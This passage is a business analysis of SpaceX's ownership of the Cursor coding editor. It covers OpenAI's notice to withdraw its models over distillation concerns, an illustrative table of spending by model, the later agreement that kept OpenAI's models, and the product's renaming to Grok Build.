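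That was good for Anysphere's former owners, if they can sell at a similar price once the restrictions end. It is weak evidence of whether SpaceX got a bargain, because rockets, satellites and data center leases affect its share price far more than Cursor does.

### How OpenAI nearly left

PitchBook called the freedom to choose among models Cursor's strongest "moat". It expected SpaceX to end that freedom by steering users toward Grok, and warned that this could alienate the people who made the product valuable.

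SpaceX had good commercial reasons to keep other companies' models in Cursor. Four in five Cursor users worked with at least two families of models, and anyone who could no longer get Claude in Cursor could install Claude Code. Anysphere had also been selling Composer alongside its suppliers' models since October 2025, so Cursor was no longer neutral between its own models and its suppliers' even before SpaceX arrived.

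The threat came instead from a supplier, OpenAI. On August 28, it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, and it proposed November 12 as the last day. Until then, it would not supply any new models, including Astra, its next major release. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice available.

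OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, describes that violation as the use of OpenAI's model outputs. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, lets a developer copy some of a competitor's progress cheaply.

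Cursor makes this problem harder to solve. Whenever a programmer picks a GPT model in Cursor, OpenAI's output passes through software that now belongs to a company with competing models. SpaceX wanted to improve Grok with records of how programmers work with AI, and the records of GPT sessions are full of OpenAI's output. Musk mentioned "a lot" of Cursor data but didn't say whether it included those sessions. The data and the choice of models were both reasons to buy Anysphere, but the more freely SpaceX uses the data, the less the suppliers will want to offer their models through Cursor.

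SpaceX surely saw this coming in June. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf while that company was in talks with OpenAI. The lawyers had considered the possibility too, since the merger agreement kept SpaceX from backing out merely because the deal had damaged relations with "model partners".

#### How much 5% of traffic is worth

Hart cites Truell as saying that OpenAI's models account for 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. The share of Cursor's programmers who use them could be higher, because many may use GPT only occasionally, for a second opinion or a hard problem, and so generate few tokens with it.

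An example supports Thibault Sottiaux's objection that tokens are a poor measure of value. Suppose OpenAI's models process 5% of tokens and cost five times as much per token as other models, roughly the price difference between GPT-5.4 and Composer 2.

| | Tokens | Relative price | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 5 | 5 | 25 | 21% |
| All other models | 95 | 1 | 95 | 79% |

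The true share was probably lower, because many of the other tokens came from Claude, which isn't cheap either. But 5% of traffic could easily have accounted for 10% of what customers spent on models.

#### From notice to a new agreement

OpenAI gave notice of its withdrawal in August, but its existing models stayed in Cursor throughout. Some reports wrongly say the withdrawal took place, either in August or on November 12.

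| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | OpenAI gives notice and withholds new models |
| November 12 | The deadline arrives, and OpenAI extends it |
| November 30 | SpaceX renames Cursor "Grok Build" |
| December 2 | OpenAI and SpaceX announce a new agreement |

The new agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product and opens Astra to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). SpaceX's announcement lists the entire GPT-6 family as available, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. The emphasis on outputs suggests that distillation was the main obstacle.

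Constantin notes that even after a complete cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor at standard prices with their own API keys, which are access codes that bill the user directly. That would have been a nuisance for individuals and perhaps a bigger one for companies that wanted a single bill. But under the August decision, Cursor's users did have to wait about three months for OpenAI's new models in the autumn.

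Anthropic and Google stayed too. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX while selling it models through Cursor. To SpaceX, the lease is worth more than three times Cursor's annualized revenue. Either side can end the lease at short notice, so both have a strong reason to avoid a dispute over Cursor.

PitchBook's prediction about neutrality has not come true so far, at least if neutrality means that programmers can still choose the leading models. But SpaceX could favor Grok in less visible ways. For example, it could make Cursor's Auto setting, which picks the model for the user, choose Grok more often while leaving the other models on the menu. Customers might not mind if the results were good and the price was low.

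### From Cursor to Grok Build

On November 30, SpaceX renamed Cursor's desktop program Grok Build, the name of its existing coding tool for the terminal. The terminal tool now runs on Cursor's agent harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits that harness with making Cursor popular.

SpaceX also rewrote the window in which programmers manage their agents, and it no longer depends on the internal structure of VS Code. SpaceX says the new version responds three times as fast and can run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once, and that a small team using Grok Build finished the rewrite in weeks instead of months. These claims fit the direction Cursor was taking before the sale.

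Existing users keep their editor, their saved agent sessions and their access to other companies' models. 凤凰网 reports that the terminal tool can also import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started in Claude Code or Codex. This makes it easier for SpaceX to win customers from its two main rivals. But those rivals can copy the idea, and customers who switch this way can usually move their work elsewhere later.

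The new name is a bigger risk than the new software. In *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, Ehsan (2026) worries that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about models, and that SpaceX has now put one supplier's name on it. Ehsan wrote on December 1 that the outcome could depend on whether a rival kept supplying its models. OpenAI agreed to do so the next day.

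That removed the most immediate danger, but the name itself is still a problem. Cursor was the stronger brand among programmers, with far more users than the original Grok Build. A company choosing a coding tool may now assume that it would be buying Grok, even though the editor also offers Claude and GPT. SpaceX presumably hopes instead that programmers who come for the editor will try Grok because it is there. The revenue reported so far ends in September, two months before the change, so the fourth-quarter results will be the first that could show any effect.
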